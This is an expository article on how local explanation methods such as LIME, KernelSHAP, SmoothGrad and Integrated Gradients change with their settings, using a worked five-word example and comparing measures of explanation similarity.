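# Explanation consistency: how far local explanations change with their length, sample size and other settings

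## What a local explanation is and which settings it depends on

A local explanation is an account of which parts of an input drove one particular prediction of a machine-learning model. Here, a model is a program that takes an input, such as a film review, a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a score, such as how likely the review is to be favourable. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule for computing the score by fitting it to a large set of past examples. The result is often a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that one can sometimes read the code of such a model and check the value of every coefficient, and still find it very hard to say how the model reached a given prediction. This is why such models are commonly called "black boxes".

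The explanation is usually a short list of features with weights. A feature is a piece of the input that a person can recognise, such as a word or a symptom, and its weight measures how far it pushed the score up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu for one patient, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can check that list against medical knowledge. Such lists can also reveal that an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of posts it had not seen before, but the words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in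 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The list depends on the model, the input and the settings of the explanation method. Every method has such settings, called hyper-parameters in the literature, which include how many features to report and how many altered copies of the input to try. The user must choose them or accept the defaults, so two people who explain the same prediction of the same model with the same method can get different lists. Explanation consistency is the requirement that an explanation survive such changes of setting.

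### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model and never looks inside it. The thought behind it is that a model may be hopelessly complicated as a whole while a simple formula imitates it tolerably well near one input. LIME alters the input many times, records how the score moves, and fits a simple formula, the surrogate, to the results. In order:

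1. LIME divides the input into $d$ features that can be on or off. In a text these are the distinct words. In a picture they are superpixels, patches of similar colour. In a row of a table, a feature is on when a value falls into the same range as the value in the original row. A string of ones and zeros, $z$, then describes any altered copy.
2. It produces $m$ altered copies, the perturbed samples. For pictures, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe, LIME flips a fair coin for each patch and paints over the losers with the patch's average colour. For text it first draws at random how many words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of them.
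3. It runs the model on each sample $i$ and notes the score $y_i$.
4. It gives each sample a weight $\pi_i = \exp(-D_i^2/2\nu^2)$, where $D_i$ is the distance between the sample and the original and $\nu$, the kernel width, decides how quickly samples lose weight as they move away.
5. It selects the $k$ features that will appear in the explanation.
6. It fits a linear surrogate to the scores, using those $k$ features.
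7. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the weights of the features.

The distance in step 4 depends only on how much of the input is missing. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derive $D = 1-\sqrt{1-t}$ for a text missing a fraction $t$ of its words. At the default width of 0.25, a sample missing half its words gets about half the weight of an intact copy, and one missing 90% gets about 2%.

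The fit in step 6 is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The large bracket is the difference between the model's score on sample $i$ and the surrogate's prediction. Squaring makes all differences positive and gives extra weight to large ones, while $\pi_i$ gives more weight to samples near the original input. The term with $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau treat it as negligible because $\lambda$ is 1 by default, while the first term grows with the number of samples, which is in the thousands.

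The algorithm Ribeiro and colleagues published takes the number of samples and the "length of explanation" as inputs. They held the length constant in their experiments and left other values to future work. Their view that the method was "fairly robust to sampling noise" turned out to be optimistic. When Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, explained one prediction 100 times with 1,000 fresh samples each time, only three features were consistently in the top five. More samples help, but each one requires a run of the model. In 2016 an explanation from 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

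### A five-word document

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Take a document of five words and a model that scores it by the formula

$$f = 0.40z_1+0.30z_2+0.28z_3+0.20\,s_4s_5$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if a sample keeps word $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $s_j = 2z_j-1$ codes the same information as +1 or −1. Each of the first three words adds a fixed amount when present. The last two together add 0.20 when both are present or both are absent, and subtract 0.20 when only one is present. "Not" and "bad" in a film review behave a little like this. The full document scores 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 1.18. Removing word 4 lowers the score to 0.78, and removing word 5 as well returns it to 1.18.

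Three simplifications keep the calculations short. Each word is kept with probability one half, independently of the others, as in LIME for images. All samples count equally, as they would with an infinitely wide kernel. The surrogate is fitted by ordinary least squares, so there is no $\lambda$ term.

As the sample size grows without limit, the weights approach fixed values, and these make up the converged explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui proved this for the picture version of LIME (without the $\lambda$ term and without feature selection), and Mardaoui and Garreau did the same for text. *GLIME* (2023) puts the target in general form, as one regression over all possible on-off patterns, of which the $m$ samples give an estimate. With coin-flip deletion and equal weights, the formula of Garreau and Mardaoui is short:

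$$\beta_j = 2\big(E[f \mid z_j=1]-E[f]\big)$$

$E[f]$ is the average score over all patterns, and $E[f \mid z_j=1]$ is the average over those that keep word $j$. The overall average lies midway between the averages with and without the word, so the weight is the difference between those two averages.

| Word | Average score with the word | Average score without it | Converged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
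| 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

When word 1 is present, the average output is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.69. Words 2 and 3 are each present half of the time and contribute 0.15 and 0.14 on average, while the pair term averages zero because it is positive as often as negative. Without word 1, the average output is 0.29. Word 4 gets a weight of zero because its partner is present in half of the samples, so keeping word 4 raises the output as often as it lowers it.

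Five words allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns, so running the model once on each gives the converged weights exactly. A document of fifty distinct words allows about $10^{15}$ patterns, so LIME has to use a sample, which introduces some error. The weights of words 2 and 3 differ by only 0.02, so a small error can reverse their order.

### Other methods that sample or average

KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but aims it at a target from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing the winnings of a team among its players. One lets the players join in some order, notes how much the winnings change when each one arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For a model, the features are the players and the score is what they win. If $F$ is the set of all $d$ features and $f(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, the share of feature $i$ is

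$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, and there are soon too many subsets to compute. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted regression gives the same values if a sample with $n$ features present gets the weight $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{n}\,n\,(d-n)\big]$. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of the subsets. Its weights differ a good deal from LIME's. In the five-word document, copies with one word left or one word missing get equal weight, three times that of copies with two or three words. The Shapley values are again 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0 and 0. Word 4 gets 0 because it lowers the score by 0.40 if it is added before word 5 and raises it by 0.40 if it is added after.

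SmoothGrad needs access to the inside of the model, because it works with the gradient, the list of numbers that states how much the score would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients of image networks tend to look like speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this comes from meaningless jumps at very small scales, since they saw the gradient change considerably between two images that no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

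$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $M(x)$ is the gradient at image $x$ and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. If one lets the $z$'s of the five-word document vary smoothly, SmoothGrad converges to 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.40. Words 4 and 5 come out level with word 1, since a gradient measures what happens when one word changes and the rest stay put. No choice of sample size would close that gap between SmoothGrad and the example's LIME weights, because the two methods measure different things.

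Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, also averages gradients, but along a fixed path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

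The resulting weights add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The method makes no random draws, so repeated runs with the same settings follow the same steps, but the result still depends on the number of steps. With the empty document as baseline, the exact weights of the five words are again 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0 and 0, but the sum gives word 4 a weight of $0.40/m$, which is 0.02 at 20 steps and 0.004 at 100.

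### The settings and their defaults

Most users probably encounter these settings as default values in a software package. The table lists the defaults in the Python packages LIME and SHAP, and the defaults for Integrated Gradients in the libraries Captum (*Integrated Gradients*) and PnPXAI (*IntegratedGradients*). For SmoothGrad, it lists the values that Smilkov and colleagues found to work when they judged the pictures by eye.

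| Method | Samples or steps | Explanation length | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text | 5,000 | 10 words | kernel width 25; cosine distance |
| LIME, tables | 5,000 | 10 features | kernel width 0.75 × √(number of columns); four ranges per column |
| LIME, pictures | 1,000 | up to 100,000 patches, 5 of them displayed | kernel width 0.25; division into patches; replacement colour |
| KernelSHAP | 2 × number of features + 2,048 | 10 features | background data that stand in for missing features |
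| SmoothGrad | little visible change above 50 | no limit, every pixel gets a value | noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 in Captum, 20 in PnPXAI | no limit | baseline, all zeros |

The widths of 25 for text and 0.25 for pictures are equivalent because the text version multiplies the distance by 100. LIME also has a rule for picking the $k$ features, and by default it uses a different rule when $k$ is greater than 6.

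These defaults are conventions that vary between packages and versions. The R version of LIME also draws 5,000 samples but has no default length, so the user has to set one. The R package kernelshap computes exact Shapley values for up to eight features, which have at most 256 subsets, so sample size is not a setting in those cases. The Python package for SHAP made ten features the default limit only in version 0.47.0. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to decide how many features to keep, or kept them all. Upgrading the package can therefore change the length of an explanation even if the user changes no settings.

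Other choices are easier to overlook because they concern what counts as a feature or as its absence. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways for LIME to cut scanned documents into patches. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber describes three ways the R package can draw new values for numerical columns: from ranges, from a bell curve, or from a smoothed copy of the data. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline to represent absent features, and *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) lists LIME and variants of SHAP among the other methods whose quality depends on the baseline. Common baselines for images are black, white and the average of the two.

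The last setting is the seed, the number that fixes the random draws of one run. LIME leaves it unset by default, so a second run with the same settings draws new samples and can return a different list.

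## What explanation consistency means and what it does not

The usual notation for explanations leaves no room for settings. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write $E(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$. If $h$ stands for the complete list of settings, from the sample size to the seed, the explanation is $E(f,x,h)$. Explanation consistency is the degree to which $E(f,x,h)$ stays the same when $h$ changes while $f$ and $x$ do not. For a stated set of settings $H=\{h_1,\dots,h_n\}$, it is the average similarity over all pairs:

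$$C(f,x;H)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{sim}\big(E(f,x,h_a),\,E(f,x,h_b)\big)$$

The function sim gives 1 for two identical explanations and less for two that differ. One simple choice among many is the share of words that two equally long lists have in common. The score for a method, rather than a single explanation, is the average of $C$ over many inputs.

The choice of $H$ can decide the result. Take the five-word document again, with its score of $0.40z_1+0.30z_2+0.28z_3+0.20\,s_4s_5$. Its LIME weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0 and 0 assumed an infinitely wide kernel, under which all samples count equally. A narrower kernel gives more influence to copies that lack only one word. Deleting word 4 alone lowers the score by 0.40, so the weights of words 4 and 5 rise. With LIME's text distance and everything else as before, the converged weights are:

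| Kernel width | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1, 4, 5 |
| close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1, 4, 5 |

Suppose the user reports the top three words. If $H$ contains the infinite width and 0.25, the lists are identical and consistency is 1. Adding 0.10 creates two more pairs of lists, each sharing only word 1, and the average drops to 0.56. Then adding widths of 20 and 30, which are practically infinite here, raises it to 0.73. The model, document and method are the same in all three cases. A consistency score therefore means little without the set of settings used, and anyone who wants a higher score can raise it by adding settings that hardly differ.

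### Six other properties with similar names

Subhash and colleagues complain that papers on explanations use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Consistency" is a bad case of this. The table distinguishes explanation consistency from six properties that are easy to confuse with it.

| Property | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation consistency | the settings | the explanation stays similar |
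| Repeatability | the seed only | the explanation stays similar |
| Input robustness | the input, slightly | the explanation stays similar |
| Stability under retraining | the model, trained again on the same data | the explanation stays similar |
| Agreement between methods | the explanation method | the explanation stays similar |
| SHAP's consistency axiom | the model, so that a feature contributes more | the feature's weight does not fall |
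| Same explanation, same prediction | the input, among inputs with one explanation | the prediction stays the same |

Repeatability is the special case in which the settings in $H$ differ only in the seed, as when LIME is run twice on one film review with 5,000 fresh samples each time. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, call this property "consistency" and measure it as the average distance between a first explanation and several later ones. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses the word the same way. A method can be perfectly repeatable and still have low explanation consistency. For example, Integrated Gradients returns the same weights every time it is run with the same settings, but a different baseline can change all of them.

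Input robustness requires that similar inputs get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed it as a key requirement in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Two loan applicants with almost the same income, for example, should get almost the same reasons. This can conflict with correctness. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to each input. Its first test separates inputs whose second feature is 2.99 from inputs where it is 3.01. The two inputs then go down different branches, and the model may use entirely different features for them, so a correct explanation has to change too. Explanation consistency avoids this conflict because it compares explanations of the same input. The model does the same computation each time, so a difference between two explanations cannot reflect a difference in what the model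 did.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, use "explanation consistency" to mean stability under retraining. They trained models of the same design several times and varied only the training seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random). Then they trained a classifier to guess which version of the model an explanation came from. If $M$ is the classifier's accuracy, their consistency is 1 minus the average of $2|M-0.5|$, so guessing at random gives 1 and perfect sorting gives 0. Neural networks scored about 33% on average, and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, about 94%. For four small networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their training seed, the classifier was right 97 to 98% of the time. The low scores are hard to interpret, because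 a classifier can exploit a tiny but systematic difference between two sets of explanations that a person would call the same. This measure also varies the model $f$ and keeps $h$ fixed.

When methods disagree, $E$ itself changes. In the five-word document, LIME with an infinite kernel gives word 4 a weight of 0 and SmoothGrad gives it 0.40. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they met such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often, which again changes $f$.

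The last two properties compare no two explanations of one prediction by one model. The consistency axiom of Lundberg and Lee is about two models, $f$ and $f'$. If

$$f'(S\cup\{i\})-f'(S)\;\ge\; f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)$$

for every set $S$ of other features, then feature $i$ must not get a lower weight in $f'$ than in $f$. Raising the coefficient of word 2 from 0.30 to 0.35, for example, must not lower its weight. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that popular methods for models made of decision trees break this rule. Exact Shapley values always obey it. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample, though, so a method with "consistent" in its description can still return different numbers on the next run.

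Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency as the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", every other photograph with that explanation should also be labelled "savannah". They prove that SHAP meets this requirement, because its weights add up to the score minus a constant, so equal weights imply equal scores. LIME does not meet it. For methods that involve random draws, they suggest using a single random seed, which leaves out the variation that repeatability measures.

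### Where surveys put the criterion

Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of robustness, to changes in the input, in the model and in the hyper-parameters of the explanation method. Only 3 of the 14 works in their overview address the third kind, which they call comparatively less explored. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, adopt the same division and then study changes in the input. Subhash and colleagues define robustness only in terms of changes in the input, and none of their four main properties (robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity) covers changes in settings.

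The largest of these surveys, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), does cover it. The survey sorts the ways of evaluating explanations proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups of metrics. One group, "Hyperparameter Sensitivity", covers how robust a method is "to changes in its configuration". Six publications contribute to this group, including Verma and Ganguly's 2019 work on search rankings, whereas 119 propose testing explanations against data with known or human-annotated answers. The usual procedure in the group, as in the formula for $C$, is to explain one input under several settings and measure how similar the results are. The survey also describes two variations. Chen and colleagues compare how well an explanation performs on other metrics, such as fidelity, as the settings change. Graziani and colleagues choose a setting's value by adjusting it step by step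 until the explanations stop changing.

Dembinsky and colleagues place the group under a property they call Consistency, next to "Setup Consistency", which means repeatability. They place input robustness under Continuity, agreement between methods mainly under Plausibility (the fit with human expectations), and the measure of Dasgupta and colleagues under Fidelity, their word for correctness. They reject the idea that different models trained on the same data should have the same explanations, since two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

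The classification is sensible, but the definition of Consistency is narrower than what is grouped under it. Dembinsky and colleagues define Consistency as always getting the same explanation for the same input and model, and trace it to whether a method is deterministic. Integrated Gradients meets that definition and could still do badly on Hyperparameter Sensitivity. Neither they nor Mishra and colleagues distinguish between kinds of settings. Mishra and colleagues give the number of perturbed samples in LIME and the baseline in Integrated Gradients as two examples of a hyper-parameter, but disagreement between explanations means something quite different in each case.

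### Better estimates and different questions

More samples bring a LIME explanation closer to a fixed target, the converged explanation, whereas a new baseline for Integrated Gradients changes the target itself. With the empty document as baseline, the five words get weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0 and 0. These add up to 0.98, the difference between the full document's score of 1.18 and the empty document's 0.20. If the baseline is instead a document that contains only word 5 and scores −0.20, the weights become 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0.40 and 0, which add up to 1.38. Word 4's weight rises from zero to tie with word 1's as the largest. Both sets of weights are exact, but they explain the score of 1.18 relative to different baseline scores.

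To make the distinction precise, split the settings $h$ into a part $q$ that fixes the target and a part that only affects how close the method gets to it. For a method that samples, the second part consists of the sample size $m$ and the seed:

$$E\big(f,x,(q,m,\text{seed})\big)\;\longrightarrow\;E^*(f,x,q)\qquad\text{as } m\to\infty$$

The converged explanation $E^*$ does not depend on the seed or the sample size $m$, so both are *estimation settings*, as is the number of steps in Integrated Gradients. Settings that belong to $q$, such as the baseline and the kernel width, are *question-changing settings*. The rows in the table of kernel widths differ even though their weights have converged, so more sampling would not make them agree.

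An explanation should stay the same, to within the precision its reader needs, whenever an estimation setting changes. The question still has one right answer, so if two runs differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the remedy is to use more samples. Explanations need not agree across settings that change the question, because different questions can have different right answers. For example, it would be unreasonable to mark Integrated Gradients down because the weight it gives word 4 changes with the baseline.

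A weaker demand does make sense for question-changing settings, because people who read explanations often have no precise question in mind. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms drove a prediction has not chosen a kernel width and probably relies on someone else's default. The doctor's conclusions should therefore hold for every width that would have been an equally reasonable choice. In the five-word document, "no word matters more than word 1" holds at all four widths. "Word 4 is irrelevant" holds only when the kernel is extremely wide, so anyone who reports it should report the width too. Low consistency across estimation settings points to an error in the numbers, but across question-changing settings it is a reason to be careful about what one concludes.

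### Hard cases

Changing the length of an explanation changes the feature weights in some methods but not in others. If a method computes all the weights first and then displays the top $k$, a smaller $k$ only hides some of them. LIME, however, fits its surrogate to the $k$ features it has selected, so a word that appears in both the five-word and ten-word explanations of a prediction can get a different weight in each. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the need to choose $k$ as one of LIME's drawbacks.

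Changing the background data that stand in for missing features in KernelSHAP can change either the estimate or the question being asked, depending on how the user picks the data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 40 rows from the training set of US census records. Another random 40 rows from those records would estimate the same average, so switching to them would change only the estimate. If the user picked 40 high earners instead, the question would become why this person's score differs from that of high earners.

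Some settings that look like technical details change what an explanation measures. By default, LIME sorts numerical columns into ranges, so the weight for age describes the effect of belonging to a certain age range. If this option is switched off, the weight is a slope, the change in the score as age increases. When Patel switched it off, the surrogate's typical fit to the model fell from 0.62 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The better fit with ranges is not a reason to use them if the user wants to know the slope.

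The most serious objection to the distinction is that it depends on the target, which methods do not always state. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. If the target is the gradient at the original image, the noise strength is an estimation setting, and too much noise distorts the estimate. But if the target is the average gradient in a neighbourhood, the noise strength defines that neighbourhood and is therefore part of the question. Lundberg and Lee's treatment of missing features raises the same problem. Their target is the expected score given the features that are present. To compute it, they assume that features are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear, in which case average values can replace the missing ones. They present these assumptions as approximations, but when features are correlated, taking more samples does not correct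 the error caused by assuming independence. Patel cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that the two versions, one "true to the model" and the other "true to the data", answer different questions, and that neither is right for every purpose.

The objection is correct, but the distinction is still useful. A study of consistency just has to define its target before sorting the settings. If the target is "LIME's weights for this text at width 0.25", then kernel width is part of the target's definition, while sample size and seed only affect how closely the computed weights match it.

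Nobody can draw infinitely many samples to see whether a gap closes, so Patel compares the gap with the one produced by changing only the seed. The experiment used a fixed model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced each person's age with the representative value of a range before the model received it, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges and two ways of setting their boundaries, for a total of six conditions. KernelSHAP and LIME then explained the predictions for the same 120 people under every condition.

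Adding ranges typically changed KernelSHAP's weight for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as changing the seed did. In LIME, the ranges changed it more than the seed did in only two of the six conditions, both with three ranges. Without this comparison, the small changes in the other four conditions could have been mistaken for important effects of the ranges. Patel cautions that the explanations with and without ranges shared their random draws, while the noise measurement compared different draws. A ratio of range effect to seed noise below 1 therefore means that the effect is smaller than the variation between runs, but it does not rule out an effect.

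The experiment also makes it hard to separate a change of settings from a change of input. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages before they reach a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with the grouped age, against background rows with grouped ages. For LIME, the two calculations differ. Whether the explanations changed depends on the measure used. In KernelSHAP's most extreme condition, the weight of age typically shifted by about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with 0.04 between seeds. But the typical person's three most important features were the same in all six conditions, so a score based on the top three would have shown perfect agreement.

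## How the similarity of two explanations is measured

Explanation consistency is an average of pairwise similarities, so its value depends on the similarity measure. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) contains a good test case in which LIME explains a short description of heartburn before and after slight changes to the text.

| Rank | Original text | Weight | Altered text | Weight |
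|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

This pair illustrates input robustness because the text changed, but the same measures apply when only the settings change. The two explanations are nearly identical if judged by their leading word, but half of the words in each list are missing from the other. Two common measures disagree in the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 for the weights and a Jaccard index of 0.33 for the lists, where 1 means identical.

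### Shared features

The simplest measure is the number of features $r$ that two lists share, divided by their length $k$. The heartburn lists share three words out of six, which gives 0.5. The Jaccard index divides by the number of different features on the two lists together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In this example the Jaccard index is 3/9, or 0.33. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and they rank pairs of lists in the same order when all the lists have the same length, since $J=r/(2k-r)$. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, average the Jaccard index over repeated runs and call the result "reiteration similarity". They point out that it considers only which features a run selected and ignores their weights. It also ignores their order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) observe in *Comparing Top k Lists* that a top-ten list and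 its reverse overlap completely.

Overlap also treats words with similar meanings as different features. The heartburn pair scores lower because one explanation has "vomit" where the other has "puked". Treating them as one feature would raise the Jaccard index to 4/8. *MCIR* (2026) uses a similar idea for features that are correlated in the data. Its "Group-Jaccard" sorts correlated features into groups and compares the groups, so picking a different member of the same group doesn't count as a disagreement. The score depends on how strong a correlation is required for two features to share a group, and that threshold has to be chosen. Whether such exchanges should count as disagreements depends on the reader. A lender that may legally use income but not postcode will care which of the two appears in the explanation, however closely they are correlated.

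### Rankings

Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau compare the order of the features. If $R_j$ and $R'_j$ are the ranks of feature $j$ in two explanations of all $d$ features, and there are no ties, they are

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j (R_j-R'_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of feature pairs that come in the same order in both explanations, and $D$ is the number that come in opposite orders. Both measures run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for random ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2017) proved in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that the average of $\rho$ over all pairs of runs equals 1 minus the ratio of the average variance of a feature's rank across runs to $(d^2-1)/12$, the variance under random ranking.

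Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson raise this weakness of Kendall's tau for search results in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. Suppose a noisy run on the five-word document ranks word 2 above word 1. One of the ten pairs is now in the wrong order, so $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A run that swaps words 4 and 5 gets the same scores, even though both words have a converged weight of zero and their order is arbitrary.

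A similarity measure can also ignore the sign of a weight. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by the absolute size of their weights before computing either correlation. A word whose weight changes from +0.30 to −0.30 therefore keeps its rank, although it now counts against the prediction.

A more basic problem is that rank correlations need both explanations to rank the same features. The heartburn lists contain nine different words, and only three are on both. For those three, $\tau$ is 1/3, but this ignores the six words on which the lists disagree most. Fagin and colleagues include them by inferring the order where they can. If "eat" is on a list and "vomit" is not, "eat" must rank higher on that list. Each pair of words that the two lists put in opposite orders adds one point to the distance between them. When two words are both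 on one list and both missing from the other, their order on the second list is unknown, so the pair adds a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with 1/2 as the neutral choice. With that choice, the distance between the heartburn lists is 15 points, compared with 51 for two lists of six with no word in common.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete and share only some items. They also wanted high ranks to count for more than low ones. RBO looks at the first item on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and takes a weighted average of the overlaps:

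$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}p^{\,t-1}A_t$$

$A_t$ is the share of the first $t$ items that the two lists have in common. The persistence $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a small $p$ concentrates the weight at the top of the lists. The result ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

Because real lists are finite, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ends the sum at the last rank and adds the term $p^kA_k$, for lists of length $k$, which assumes that the final overlap continues indefinitely. For the heartburn pair, the overlaps at depths one to six are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. With $p=0.5$ the score is 0.75, the value that *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) gives for its heartburn example. With $p=0.9$ it drops to 0.56. In the five-word document with $p=0.5$, exchanging words 1 and 2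 lowers the score to 0.50, while exchanging words 4 and 5 lowers it only to 0.98. An RBO score therefore needs to be reported with its value of $p$. RBO also ignores the weights, so it treats a change in first place the same whether the top two words had nearly equal weights or very different ones.

Similarity measures also need a rule for ordering words of equal weight. If software lists tied words alphabetically, they come out in the same order every time, which artificially raises the similarity. Breaking ties at random adds noise. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) compared breaking ties at random with breaking them by document number in search results. The choice changed RBO by more than the usual two-decimal precision in 10% of comparisons between real rankings and 66% of comparisons between artificial ones. They also derived a version of RBO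 that gives the average over every possible order of the tied items without computing each one.

### Weights and heatmaps

Cosine similarity compares the weights directly. If $w$ and $w'$ are the two lists of weights, with zeros for features that an explanation leaves out, then

$$\cos(w,w')=\frac{\sum_j w_jw'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j'^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1, when the two explanations are identical except that every sign is reversed, to 1, when their weights are proportional. Large weights dominate it. In the test pair, "heartburn" accounts for 93% of the numerator, and removing that word lowers the cosine from 0.95 to 0.61. Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so an explanation and a copy with every weight doubled have a similarity of 1.

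The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_j(w_j-w'_j)^2}$, does reflect a doubling. It is 0 for identical explanations and has no upper limit, which makes a single value hard to judge. For the heartburn pair it is 0.73, but it would be 73 if the model's score were in percentage points instead of fractions. One remedy is to divide the distance by the size of the first explanation, $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, which gives 38% for the heartburn pair.

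Similar conflicts appear in larger tests. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) explained models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and altered the inputs slightly. For XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, the cosine similarity was 0.997, but the median Jaccard index of the top five features was only 0.667, the value for two lists that differ in one feature out of five. A developer who reported only the cosine would miss that the five features shown to a user often include a new one.

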